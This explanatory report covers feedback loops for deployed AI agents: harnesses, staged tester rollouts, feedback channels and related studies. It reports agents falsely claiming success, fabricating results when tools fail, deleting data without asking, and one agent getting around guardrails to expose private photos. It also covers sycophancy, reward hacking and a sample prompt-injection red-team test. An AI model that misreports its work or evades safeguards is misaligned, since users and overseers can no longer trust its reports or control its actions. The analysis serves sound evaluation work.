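# Using Feedback from Developers and Users to Improve Deployed AI Agents

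## How a feedback loop for an AI agent works

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to complete a task, for example by editing files or using websites. Companies that sell agents often let a limited group try an unfinished version, track how they use it and what they say about it, and change the agent in response. They then repeat the process with more people. Anthropic developed its coding agent, Claude Code, this way. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the team first relied on comments from employees and outside users, and added systematic tests later.

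Ordinary software companies use a similar feedback loop. Agents need feedback more because nobody writes their behaviour line by line, and developers can't predict from the code what an agent will do with a user's files.

### Agents and harnesses

An agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until it has finished or needs a person, whereas a chatbot answers and waits. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent submitting receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses a category and submits the expense through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop to ask whether to look up the expense policy, and then continue.

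A model needs a harness to do any of this. The harness is the software around the model, made up of its standing instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Anthropic counts the tools separately, while *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) includes everything that mediates between the model and its working environment. The broader definition is more useful for repairing an agent because it covers nearly everything a company can change without retraining the model.

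An agent's performance depends a good deal on its harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding test in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2% of tasks in one harness and 12% in another, though the test had only 50 tasks, so the difference is roughly one solved task versus six. They also cite a larger, more convincing comparison in which a package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. When a user complains that "the model" is bad, the problem may therefore be the harness.

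### Why agents fail differently from chatbots

A reader can see a chatbot's wrong answer and ignore it. Agents are harder to supervise, partly because their tasks can be long. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026.

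Small errors pile up over long tasks. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them repeatedly edit a real document and then reverse the edit, so that a faultless model would end with the original. After 20 edits, the best models of early 2026 had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. The first few edits were a poor guide to the rest, so a five-minute trial of an agent won't reveal this damage. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 after two edits, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1. Most of these runs used models without tools, but four models were also tested with a basic harness and did slightly worse.

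Agents also make changes themselves. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked OpenAI's ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was unclear about whether to delete cells or entire rows. ChatGPT chose rows without asking or making a backup, and the user discovered the mistake after running the code. An agent would have run the code itself instead of leaving that step to the user.

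In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, though a Claude model made the classification. An agent can ask the user before acting, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Many of those prompts are for harmless commands, but a rate that high still suggests that many people approve them without reading.

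Users may never see what an agent actually did, which is a problem for anyone who relies on their feedback. For example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer-service runs from eight families of models. In the airline and retail tasks, 45–48% of the failed runs ended with the agent claiming success. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. Advani considers this checking a plausible but unproven reason for the gap.

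Missing data can produce the same effect. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) broke agents' tools on purpose. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. A user who receives such a figure has no reason to complain about it. Across the four agents they tested, most of which ran on fairly small models, between 6% and 26% of the runs with broken tools ended in a confident wrong answer.

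People catch many failures by looking at an agent's output. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows one personal-assistant agent in continuous use that had 4,286 automated software tests. People looking at the output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, while the tests and health checks kept passing during most of the incidents. This evidence comes from a single system, but it is a fair argument for listening to users.

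### The six steps

The loop has six steps: release the agent to some users, record what happens, diagnose problems, change the agent, test the change, and release it more widely. This section illustrates all six with one invented example. A company has built an agent that edits spreadsheets. A conference organiser gives it a list of 400 registrations and asks it to "clear the hotel bookings of everyone who cancelled". She wants it to empty 23 cells in the hotel column. The agent instead deletes the 23 entire rows, including names and payment details, and replies that it has cleared 23 hotel bookings.

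1. Release to some users. The organiser belongs to a research preview, a release that the company offers to a limited group as unfinished, partly to gather feedback. She is an outside tester: a developer, customer or user who does not work for the company and tries the agent before or during release. Real previews can be quite small. TechRadar's *Claude is coming to your spreadsheets* put the first group for Anthropic's Excel agent at about 1,000 people.
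2. Record. The company keeps a trace, the record of one agent run: inputs, steps, tool calls and results. Two days later the organiser needs the payment details for refunds and writes to support that her attendees have vanished. The trace alone would have looked like a success, and her message alone would not have told the company whether the agent had deleted the rows or merely hidden them.
3. Diagnose. An engineer searches the traces for other requests to "clear" something that ended in deleted rows, and finds a few dozen, most of them without a complaint. The wording was ambiguous each time. But the harness also turns out to have a tool for deleting rows and none for emptying cells.
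4. Change. That afternoon the company makes every row deletion wait for the user's approval. Over the following week it adds a tool that empties cells.
5. Test. The team writes a set of requests and checks the finished spreadsheets, ignoring the agent's own account of them. Some of the requests really do call for deleting rows, because an agent that had stopped deleting anything would otherwise pass. If the new version fails, the team returns to the diagnosis.
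6. Release more widely. All paying customers get the changed agent. Their spreadsheets contain things that no tester's did, so the recording starts again.

Based on public information, Anthropic's Excel agent appears to have followed a similar path. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic opens Claude's improved Excel integration to all Pro subscribers*, the version released to Pro subscribers in January 2026 avoids overwriting existing cells. Anthropic's documentation now also describes a warning that appears before the agent overwrites data. Neither source says that testers' complaints prompted the change, so Anthropic may have been responding to feedback or may have planned the feature all along.

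### Kinds of feedback and kinds of test

The table defines the main terms, with examples from the spreadsheet agent.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structured feedback | Feedback in a form the company fixed in advance, such as a rating, a label or a choice between two answers | The user picks "changed the wrong cells" from a menu |
| Explicit rating | A score the user gives on purpose; one type of structured feedback | A thumbs-down on the finished sheet |
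| Unstructured feedback | Free comments, bug reports, forum posts and remarks made to the agent during a task | "Where did my attendees go?" |
| Implicit signal | User behaviour that the company reads as a judgement, such as keeping an edit, repeating a request or leaving | The user presses undo within a minute |
| Evaluation | A repeatable test with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule | A program compares 200 finished sheets with the correct versions |
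| A/B test | A comparison in which the company randomly gives users one of two versions | Half the users get the new tool, and the company counts how often each half presses undo |
| Red-teaming | Deliberate attempts to make a system fail, by staff (internal) or by invited outsiders (external) | A tester hides "email this file to me" in a cell to see whether the agent obeys |

The hidden instruction in the last row is a prompt injection, which is an instruction placed in content an agent reads to make it act against its user. Red-teaming is a good way to look for this kind of danger, but it finds only what the testers think to try.

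The other methods have gaps too. Anthropic says that user feedback reveals problems developers did not anticipate, but that it is sparse and self-selected, and users rarely explain why something failed. Self-selection is one source of selection bias, the error that arises when the people, tasks or failures a company observes differ systematically from those that matter. A/B tests measure outcomes for real users, but they take days or weeks and reveal little about the causes. Developers can run an evaluation on every change without affecting users, but the results can be badly misleading if the tasks do not resemble real ones.

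Free text is the hardest kind of feedback to count, but often the most informative. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) derives a classification of failures from Reddit posts by people who had delegated tasks to agents. Implicit signals are plentiful and easy to collect, but an undo may only mean that the user thought of a better approach.

### What a company can change

Five parts of an agent are open to change. The order below runs roughly from quickest to slowest.

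1. Permissions settle whether an action runs automatically, waits for approval or never runs. A company can switch a default for everybody at once. Anthropic announced on August 7, 2026 that an automated check would replace most manual approvals in Claude Code on several plans, and new sessions started using it a week later, although Anthropic had spent months testing the check beforehand.
2. Standing instructions are text that the model reads in every run. Editing them takes minutes, but they are weaker than permissions: as Gertler and colleagues point out, the model sees such guidance and may still not follow it.
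3. Tools take longer, since engineers have to write and test code. In the invented case this is the real repair, because the agent had no good way to empty a cell.
4. Stored memory is what the agent keeps from one session to the next. Suppose the organiser's agent has saved a note that "clear" means "delete the row". It could go on making the mistake after the company has repaired everything else, and the company would have to find such notes account by account.
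5. Model weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Changing them can alter behaviour anywhere, so the company has to test far more than the fault it set out to repair.

An episode at OpenAI illustrates the difference in speed between changing a model's instructions and changing its weights. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it sycophantic, meaning that it pleased or agreed with users at the expense of truth or their own interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that staff changed the standing instructions late on a Sunday night. They began restoring the previous weights on Monday, which took about 24 hours even though OpenAI already had that model.

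In the other episode, several OpenAI models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the scoring used in training. Staff corrected the training, but GPT-5.5 had started training before they found the cause. When they noticed the habit in GPT-5.5, they added an instruction to Codex, the company's coding agent, to curb it.

However, new weights can sometimes be released quickly. Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new weights for its coding model Composer as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

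### Feedback as evidence and feedback as a score

Cursor's method depends on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward signal. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this process many times. OpenAI combines several signals for ChatGPT, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The balance between these signals shapes how the model behaves. The training program uses only the score, so a rule that gives a point for every emptied cell produces an agent that empties cells.

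Developers can use a thumbs-down on the organiser's spreadsheet in two ways. An engineer can treat it as evidence of a failure, open the trace and find the missing rows. Or a program can convert it into a low score and train the model to avoid whatever led to that score.

Sheahan describes how OpenAI used feedback as evidence of possible mistakes by ChatGPT. Where users' settings allowed it, AI models searched past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then worked out whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in conversations where the mood worsened. Many of these conversations could still be false alarms, but that is tolerable because OpenAI uses a worsening mood only to choose which conversations to investigate, and does not train the model to improve users' moods.

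At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues turn users' responses into reward signals, use these to update all the model's weights, run a set of evaluations and release the result. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and both measures are user reactions. They show that users objected less, which is good evidence of better code but not proof.

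Misleading feedback does much more harm when it is used as a training score. An engineer can lose an afternoon to a misleading complaint, but training on misleading scores changes the model's weights and affects every user. Suppose that most users whose rows the agent deleted gave a thumbs-up, because its message sounded right and they had not yet looked at the sheet. An engineer could still find the fault from one angry email, but training on the ratings would reward the agent for deleting rows and sending a message that sounds right. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

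The two uses sometimes overlap. A company that repeatedly runs A/B tests and always keeps the version with more thumbs-up is also optimising for thumbs-up, though slowly and through human decisions. The uses can also interfere with each other. Once a company has trained an agent to avoid thumbs-downs, a fall in thumbs-downs is weaker evidence that the agent fails less often, because it may only have become better at sounding as if it has finished the task.

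## Recruiting outside testers and widening access in stages

Companies usually release a new agent in stages, starting with their own staff, then a few invited customers, then a preview for people who join a waitlist or pay for a particular plan. They can then turn it on for a random sample of ordinary users before releasing it to everyone. Each group is larger than the last, so a fault that the company finds early harms fewer people.

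Companies label these stages differently. Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* (2026) uses "research preview" for features that are likely to change significantly and "beta" for features that are stable enough for regular use. Anthropic drops some of these features before general release.

### What each stage can teach

Staff are the easiest testers to reach, and an engineer can go through a trace with them in person. They also tend to investigate failures that a customer would ignore. At Meta, an employee asked the company's personal agent, Muse, to watch for tickets that sell out quickly. According to Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*, Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors. A customer might have assumed no tickets had come up. But staff know how the agent works, and tend to phrase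 requests in ways it can handle.

Invited customers bring work that the company would struggle to invent, such as real contracts or a ten-year-old codebase. Many also have their own tests. But these customers are few, and they may hold back criticism to stay on good terms with the company.

A waitlist or paid preview adds thousands of requests from people using the agent on their ordinary, messy inboxes. OpenAI promised a similar opt-in "alpha" phase after its sycophantic update. But people who volunteer to try an unfinished agent differ from those who don't, which skews the findings.

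A random slice of users is the first group that includes people who never asked for the agent. Batches admitted from a waitlist don't include such people, even if the company draws the names at random, because everyone on the list chose to join it. With a random slice, the company can also compare the users who have the agent with similar users who don't.

Full release reveals the rarest failures and the reactions of people who don't use the agent. The Indian Express reports that a large online retailer blocked Muse from its shopping site shortly after the launch, citing privacy and security risks. A small trial would probably not have revealed this problem, because a retailer has little reason to block an agent that only a few hundred testers use.

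### Early access to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four customers tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. They got a pre-production version only days before the release. They build their own products on Claude, so they needed to know whether they could switch their users to the new model on launch day.

Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, tested the model on BigLaw Bench, its own benchmark of legal work. The model scored 90.2%, with full marks on 40% of the tasks, and was the first from Anthropic to pass 90%. Harvey also had experienced lawyers try it on legal tasks. After a single query, one of them was impressed by how analytical the answer was.

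Bolt.new and Lovable, which both make app-building software, ran tests on the model and had their own developers build apps with it. Bolt.new's automated tests covered build quality, bug fixing, understanding of a codebase and visual design. Its developers built and deployed trial apps, and by the end of the first day they had filled a shared document with apps and observations. Lovable ran benchmarks and "vibe checks", its term for having engineers build apps to get a feel for the model. Its engineering lead retried a side project involving subway maps and itineraries that earlier models had got stuck on.

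Engineers at Shopify used the model in planning routines they had already built around Claude. One engineer had it translate a large code library from TypeScript to Ruby and check the result against the library's existing tests.

A benchmark lets a team compare the new model with the old one on identical tasks, but hands-on work can turn up things that nobody thought to score. For example, the previous model had tried and failed more than five times to fix a chart bug for a bolt.new developer. Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first attempt. Eight searches were running at once, and other queries were bypassing a limit on how often the app could send requests.

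That detail is more informative than a score, but the developer picked the bug because the old model had failed on it. Problems chosen this way can show improvement, but not whether the new model has become worse at something the old one did well. All four teams began with their hardest problems, which is reasonable when they have only days. A company that wants to find regressions should also ask its testers to rerun some routine jobs.

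Bolt.new's testers did not share their impressions early on, so that they would not bias each other. Other companies could easily copy this rule. If the first tester posts that the model is bad at layouts, the next nine will look for bad layouts, and the company can no longer treat ten complaints as ten independent findings. Sharing becomes useful once everyone has written down their own impressions, because testers can then try to reproduce each other's failures.

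This account comes from Anthropic and is mostly praise. Anthropic says that some feedback was negative and that testers' assessments directly shape the version it ships, but it doesn't describe any fault a tester found or any change that followed. A few days leave little time for retraining, so Anthropic could more plausibly have chosen between nearly finished versions or adjusted the instructions.

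Developers need to interpret even positive feedback. One Shopify engineer asked the model to move something into another menu, and was delighted when it added many details he had not requested. The same habit would be a fault in an agent that edits a customer's accounts. If Anthropic had recorded his verdict but not the trace, it would have counted this behavior as a success.

### Three personal agents in 2026

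Claude Duet, Gemini Spark and Muse are personal agents that connect to a user's email, calendar and other accounts, and keep working after the user closes the app. Their makers widened access at very different speeds.

Anthropic has moved the most slowly. On October 21, it opened a waitlist for US subscribers to its Pro and Max plans, at no extra charge (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). Its researchers had already used Duet for to-do lists and scheduling interviews. The company sends invitations in waves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. It has since extended the preview to India, where individuals must still join a waitlist, while Team plans get a public beta and larger enterprises a private one, according to People Matters' *Anthropic brings Claude Duet AI agent app to India*.

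Google announced Gemini Spark in May 2026. Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments* lists two early groups, "trusted testers" and US subscribers to the AI Ultra plan, which cost at least $100 a month. According to CBS News' *Why Google's Gemini Spark AI agent could be a game changer*, the subscribers' access started only a week after the testers'. A week of testing can reveal crashes and broken logins, but it is less likely to reveal a mistake that a user notices only when a bill arrives. The paying subscribers were therefore probably the more important test group.

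By mid-July, Google had made Spark faster and able to read comments in spreadsheets and slides (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you and is faster*). It then opened Spark to US subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan and to Ultra subscribers in most other countries, but not in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*).

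Meta made the largest jump in access. It delayed Muse's release in April to improve its security. In the weeks before the launch, Digital Trends relayed a report that Muse had moved from internal testing to a small closed alpha with invite codes. On September 8, Meta released Muse to adults across the US, with a free basic version. *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Meta built it for billions of people.

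Going straight from invitations to a free national release quickly gives a company varied users, but it leaves little chance to discover a serious fault while it can harm only a few people. Anthropic releases in waves, so it can pause between them and fix faults found in the last one. However, it learns more slowly this way, and its testers all pay for Claude already.

### Choosing the testers

The rarer the failure a company needs to find, the more testers it needs. Suppose each task has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of triggering a particular failure. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tasks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 63% after 1,000 tasks and 95% after 3,000. Twenty invited experts doing five tasks a day would need 30 working days to complete 3,000 tasks. A thousand subscribers, the number Anthropic first admitted to its browser agent, could complete them in a day or two.

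If testers notice and report the failure only one time in ten, the company needs about 30,000 tasks for the same 95% chance of hearing about it. Some failures also depend more on the person than on the task, for example on an unusual calendar or a shared family inbox, and more tasks from the same twenty people won't reveal them.

Experts are worth inviting when an ordinary user can't tell a good result from a bad one. A lawyer, for example, can spot a missing clause in a contract that a client would sign. For most everyday tasks, volunteers are better because they bring more variety, and the company can choose among them. Sada El-Balad's *أنثروبيك تطلق سلاحها الجديد* reports that Duet's waitlist form asks applicants for their company, their type of phone and the tasks they would like to delegate. These answers would let a company admit some accountants and florists instead of taking the first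 thousand people in the queue, who are likely to be software developers.

Charging testers keeps the group small, selects people with serious work to do, and helps pay for computing, but it excludes people who would use a free version. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* notes that Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, required a plan costing at least $100 a month. Duet's testers pay less, but Duet draws on the same usage limits as their other Claude tools, so experimenting with it leaves less for their normal work. This is partly why Anthropic has Duet check accounts only every few hours.

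A company can instead pay its testers, which lets it assign tedious or awkward tasks that no volunteer would choose and require a written report. But paid testers don't depend on the result, so they may miss an error that would have annoyed them in their own accounts. They are probably best for checking known risks, and volunteers for finding unexpected problems.

Developers who build on an unfinished agent need different terms, because a change can break their software. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* promises testers of two experimental features at least a week's notice of such changes, and the testers must adapt within that week. These terms suit a developer with a prototype better than one with paying customers.

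### What the agent may do and what testers should try

During a trial, a company can forbid an action, require approval for it or allow it without approval. Duet uses all three options. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), Duet may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter someone else's account, even if the user agrees. It needs approval for every payment and every new account. A separate automated check assesses whether each action matches what the user wanted.

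Google's Spark and Meta's Muse are meant to ask for approval before similar actions, such as sending emails or spending money. Approval is more informative than a ban because each refusal gives the company an example of an action that a user did not want. But it is weak protection when people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate in its coding agent at 93% in March, and the company later reported 97%.

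A company should therefore forbid irreversible actions that could ruin someone, and use approval requests only for actions the user can easily judge. Duet's requests include the recipient and content of a message, which helps users judge them. But a trial provides no evidence about the actions it forbids. If Anthropic later allows Duet to make bank transfers, it will need a new trial with a small group, however well the current preview goes.

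Relying on testers' complaints can also weaken safeguards. Duet checks outgoing messages for sensitive information, and Anthropic expects the check to miss some of it and to block some harmless messages. Testers will notice a blocked message but may never learn about a leak, so if Anthropic adjusted the check only in response to complaints, it would keep loosening the check. Anthropic needs to test for leaks separately, using messages whose contents it already knows.

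Clarence Lee, a tech entrepreneur who lectures at Cornell, told CBS News that people should start with small jobs, such as drafting emails or making a grocery list, before they hand over a credit card. This is sensible for users, but if all testers do it, the company learns mainly how the agent handles simple tasks. The company can ask testers to move on to harder tasks after a week or two, ideally with a test account or a small spending limit.

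Testers also need to know what to look at. Agents often report success when they have failed, so the most useful instruction is to open the result itself, such as the finished spreadsheet or the airline's booking page, and check it. Long tasks need a second check some hours later, because an agent told to watch for tickets might stop after 15 minutes without anyone noticing. It also helps to ask testers specific questions, such as whether the agent sends too many messages, which only the recipient can judge. Anthropic is using testers' comments to tune when Duet messages them.

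### When to widen access and when to stop

A company should write down its conditions for widening access before the trial starts. By the end of the trial, it may have announced a launch date, which can make almost any result look good enough. Meta's vice president of AI products, Vishal Shah, told Reuters that the extra months of work had brought Muse up to the "minimum bar" for release, but in his quoted remarks he didn't say what the bar was.

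In the week of the launch, Meta employees were still reporting serious faults. One said that the agent, when asked to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, had got around its guardrails and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. Meta did not comment, and may have fixed this before the release. If it hadn't, the fault was a good reason to delay, even though another employee had found Muse very useful on a three-week honeymoon, because a high average score can't make up for exposing private data.

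The table gives illustrative conditions for the invented spreadsheet agent. An agent that handles medical records would need stricter ones.

| Result during the trial | Decision |
|---|---|
| The agent permanently deletes data, or sends it to the wrong person, without approval | Suspend that ability for all testers the same day |
| The agent claims success on a wrong sheet in more than 1% of checked runs | Admit nobody new until a repaired version passes |
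| A fault returns after the company has repaired it | Admit nobody new, and reopen the diagnosis |
| Testers refuse the same kind of action again and again | Keep the approval step, and find out why the agent proposes the action |
| Staff check 3,000 runs, find no serious harm and few errors, and two more weeks pass quietly | Admit the next group |

Staff should pick the runs to check at random, because checking only runs that drew complaints would leave out the failures nobody noticed. If 3,000 runs contain no serious harm, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. Even a rate just under that limit may be too high, because an agent that performs a million tasks a day could cause hundreds of serious failures daily. The two-week wait allows for harm that surfaces late. The conference organiser noticed that her attendees' payment details were missing only when she had refunds to make.

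It also helps to change one thing at a time. In July, Google announced new features for Spark at the same time as access for more countries. If complaints had risen afterwards, its engineers would have had to work out whether the new features or the new users had caused them. The same problem arises when a company admits more people and removes an approval step in the same week.

Finally, the company should be able to withdraw the agent from the newest group without cutting off everyone else, and it should tell people what happens to their data. With Duet, disconnecting an app stops further access but does not erase what the agent has stored in its memory, so testers who leave after a bad experience have to reset that memory themselves.

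## What ratings, comments and user behaviour reveal

Once testers use an agent, the company can learn from them through six channels. Some require extra effort from the testers, while others record what they do anyway.

| Channel | What it measures | How often it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, such as a thumbs-up | The user's impression at the moment of the click | After a small share of tasks | The user may not have checked the result |
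| Side-by-side choice | Which of two results the user prefers | Only when the company produces two results and asks | Both may be wrong, and the better-looking one can win |
| Report command | A fault that the user noticed and thought worth reporting | Rarely | The user's explanation of the cause may be wrong |
| Interview | What the user was trying to do and what they expected | Only when staff arrange one | People forget details and are often polite |
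| Remark during a task | A gap between the result and what the user wanted | Often, in long conversations | The user may have changed their mind or have an unusual taste |
| Implicit signal, such as an undo | What the user did next | After nearly every task | The same behaviour can have several causes |

The most frequent signals are usually the hardest to interpret. A user may undo an agent's action within seconds, but the undo doesn't show why. An interview can reveal the reasons, but only for one person at a time. A company can use the frequent signals to decide what to investigate and the detailed ones to work out what happened.

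### Ratings and side-by-side choices

Leaving a rating takes one click, and a large company collects many ratings even if few users leave them. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating covers the whole task, which is a particular problem for agents. If an agent renames 40 files correctly but deletes one by mistake, a user could reasonably give either rating, and neither would help an engineer much.

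Trends in ratings are also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that certain worrying conversations became more common among those that users rated, but couldn't establish why. Claude, its users, or their reasons for rating may have changed. For example, if a model makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will give a thumbs-down for them, and every other kind of conversation will make up a larger share of the ratings.

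Asking users to choose between two results side by side removes the effect of some raters being stricter than others, because the same person judges both. But the company has to produce two results, which is awkward for an agent because a user can compare two drafts of an email, but the agent can't send both. With spreadsheets, the company could run two versions of the agent on separate copies and ask the user to pick one. This would take twice the computing. The options should include "both are wrong", or the company will record a preference between two bad sheets as a success for one of them.

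### Airbnb's support system

Airbnb collected structured feedback from its own customer support staff, who were well placed to judge. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the company's policies, guides and past cases, then drafts replies to customers. The "agent" in the title is the human support worker. Because a person decides what to send, the system is not an AI agent in this report's sense, but the same method of collecting feedback could work for one.

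When a customer writes, the support worker sees two drafts in random order, sometimes from different models. The worker then makes four kinds of annotation:

1. Preference: which draft is better, and by how much.
2. Adoption: whether the worker uses the draft, with a reason in free text.
3. Relevance: whether the documents that the system found were relevant to the case.
4. Missing knowledge: which policy or unwritten practice the worker needed and the system didn't find.

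Unlike a thumbs-down, these annotations can distinguish a model that ignored the right policy from a search that never found it. The first two mainly help improve the writing of replies, and the last two help improve the search.

In the pilot, 40 workers annotated more than 5,000 cases from US customers. They had time to fill in the forms because their messaging channel allowed hours for a reply. Each annotated about 11 cases a day and remained about as productive as colleagues who weren't annotating.

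Airbnb previously had people label old logs and simulated conversations, mostly in spreadsheets, and each update took three months. The live annotations cut the time per update to weeks. Zhao and colleagues compared the original system with versions trained on each kind of annotation.

| Measure | Original system | Trained on old-style annotations | Trained on live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
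| Share of all relevant documents that appeared in the top 75 results | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 results that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness score | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Overlap between the documents cited by the system and by a person | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |

Live annotation improved the original system's two search measures by 11.7% and 14.8%, and its helpfulness by 8.4%. Staff adopted the system's drafts 4.5% more often. AI models scored the helpfulness, but people also favoured the retrained system, preferring its reply in 60% of direct comparisons and the original's in 33%.

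However, the old-style annotations had already produced about half of the first gain in the table and 60% of the gain in helpfulness. The test cases also came from the live annotations, which probably favoured the system trained on them. The extra accuracy from live annotation is therefore modest, and the shorter update cycle may be the greater benefit.

Live annotations were also more reliable. Reviewers checked whether the annotations were consistent with what the workers wrote to customers. For document relevance, agreement was 92%, compared with 44% for the old method. This is probably because someone handling a case knows which policy they need, while someone reading the log later has to guess.

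In a test on about 2,000 cases, some workers annotated during the conversation and others after it. Only the reports of missing knowledge were better when made during the conversation, with agreement of 77% compared with 64% afterwards. Other companies could ask workers what knowledge was missing straight away and leave the remaining questions until the task is over.

Even feedback from trained staff needed heavy filtering. An automated check removed 34.5% of the examples before Airbnb trained the model that writes replies. Without the check, the system cited the right documents less often, though its helpfulness barely changed.

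When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the drafts that staff clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred drafts that staff had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score was 0.137. People may prefer a draft because it reads well, but check it more carefully before sending it to a customer. This is a good reason to record what people do with a result as well as what they think of it. Even so, staff may send a reply that doesn't solve the customer's problem.

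### Reports, interviews and traces

A report command lets users send complaints from inside the product. In Claude Code, typing `/feedback` sends Anthropic a copy of the full conversation, including code, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Claude Code also sometimes asks how a session is going, but that survey records only the rating. If bad ratings doubled after an update, Anthropic could see there was a problem, but engineers would need the reports to find it.

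A company should connect every report to its trace, because users describe symptoms, and one fault can produce complaints that seem unrelated. If an agent deletes rows, one user may write that attendees have vanished, another that the totals are wrong and a third that half the invitations never went out. An engineer with the traces can see the same tool call in all three. Two users can also make the same complaint about different faults.

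The trace should include the version of the model and harness, since a company may change the harness several times a week. It should also include the state of the files before and after the run, and the time the user gave the feedback. A user who gives a thumbs-up ten seconds after the agent's final message is judging the message, while one who gives it the next day is more likely to be judging the work.

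Sometimes the company can't get the whole trace. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that feedback from its business products excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied it into the conversation. This protects documents that belong to other people. But if an agent misread a contract in Google Drive, an engineer could see the wrong summary but not the contract. The company would have to ask the user for the relevant passage or rebuild the case with an invented document.

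Interviews are slow, but they are the only channel in which staff can ask what the user expected to happen. They can also uncover tasks that people decided not to give the agent, which its traces don't record. An interviewer should go through the trace with the user, because few people remember what they typed several days ago. A dozen interviews can suggest why people distrust an agent with their calendar, but they can't establish how many people do. Interviews also produce data, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes Anthropic's policy as covering participants' answers and the associated account data.

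### The dispute over remarks made in conversation

Users often comment during a task without being asked. The company already has these comments in its traces, including corrections such as "No, the other column". Researchers disagree about how useful such comments are for improving a model. The two main studies used chatbot conversations, but people say similar things to agents.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled users' messages in 109 public conversations. They counted a message as feedback if the user rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake, asked for something that was missing or praised the answer. More than half of users' later messages contained feedback, but praise was rare. The share of messages with feedback is probably lower in conversations generally, because about two-thirds of the sample came from a set in which earlier researchers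 had found feedback.

Refusals made up less than 3% of the chatbots' answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so most complaints were about poor answers rather than refusals. Praise could be misleading, because some users praised a chatbot for going along with a harmful request so that it would continue. Users' remarks were also difficult to find automatically. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the messages that people had labelled as feedback. Newer models may do better, but a company should check its own detector against hand-labelled traces.

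Liu and colleagues then tested whether the remarks could improve a model. They took requests whose first answers users had criticized and had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers, one from the request alone and the other from the request, the old answer and the user's remark. They trained two small models on each set.

Training with remarks gave better results in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short two-part questions, and practically the same result in the fourth. On WildBench, which uses longer and more detailed requests, it gave worse results in all four. For example, the small model Vicuna-7B, when trained on WildChat conversations, scored 6.86 on MT-Bench with remarks and 6.38 without. On WildBench, it scored 23.4 with remarks and 28.0 without. Its WildBench score before any of this training was 26.0, so training with remarks made it worse.

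Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that remarks do help and that automated judges miss the improvement. They began with 500 difficult requests and good answers to them, then had a model spoil each answer in four different ways, producing 2,000 answers with known faults. In one example, the model shortened a database command for deleting inactive accounts so that it would delete every account.

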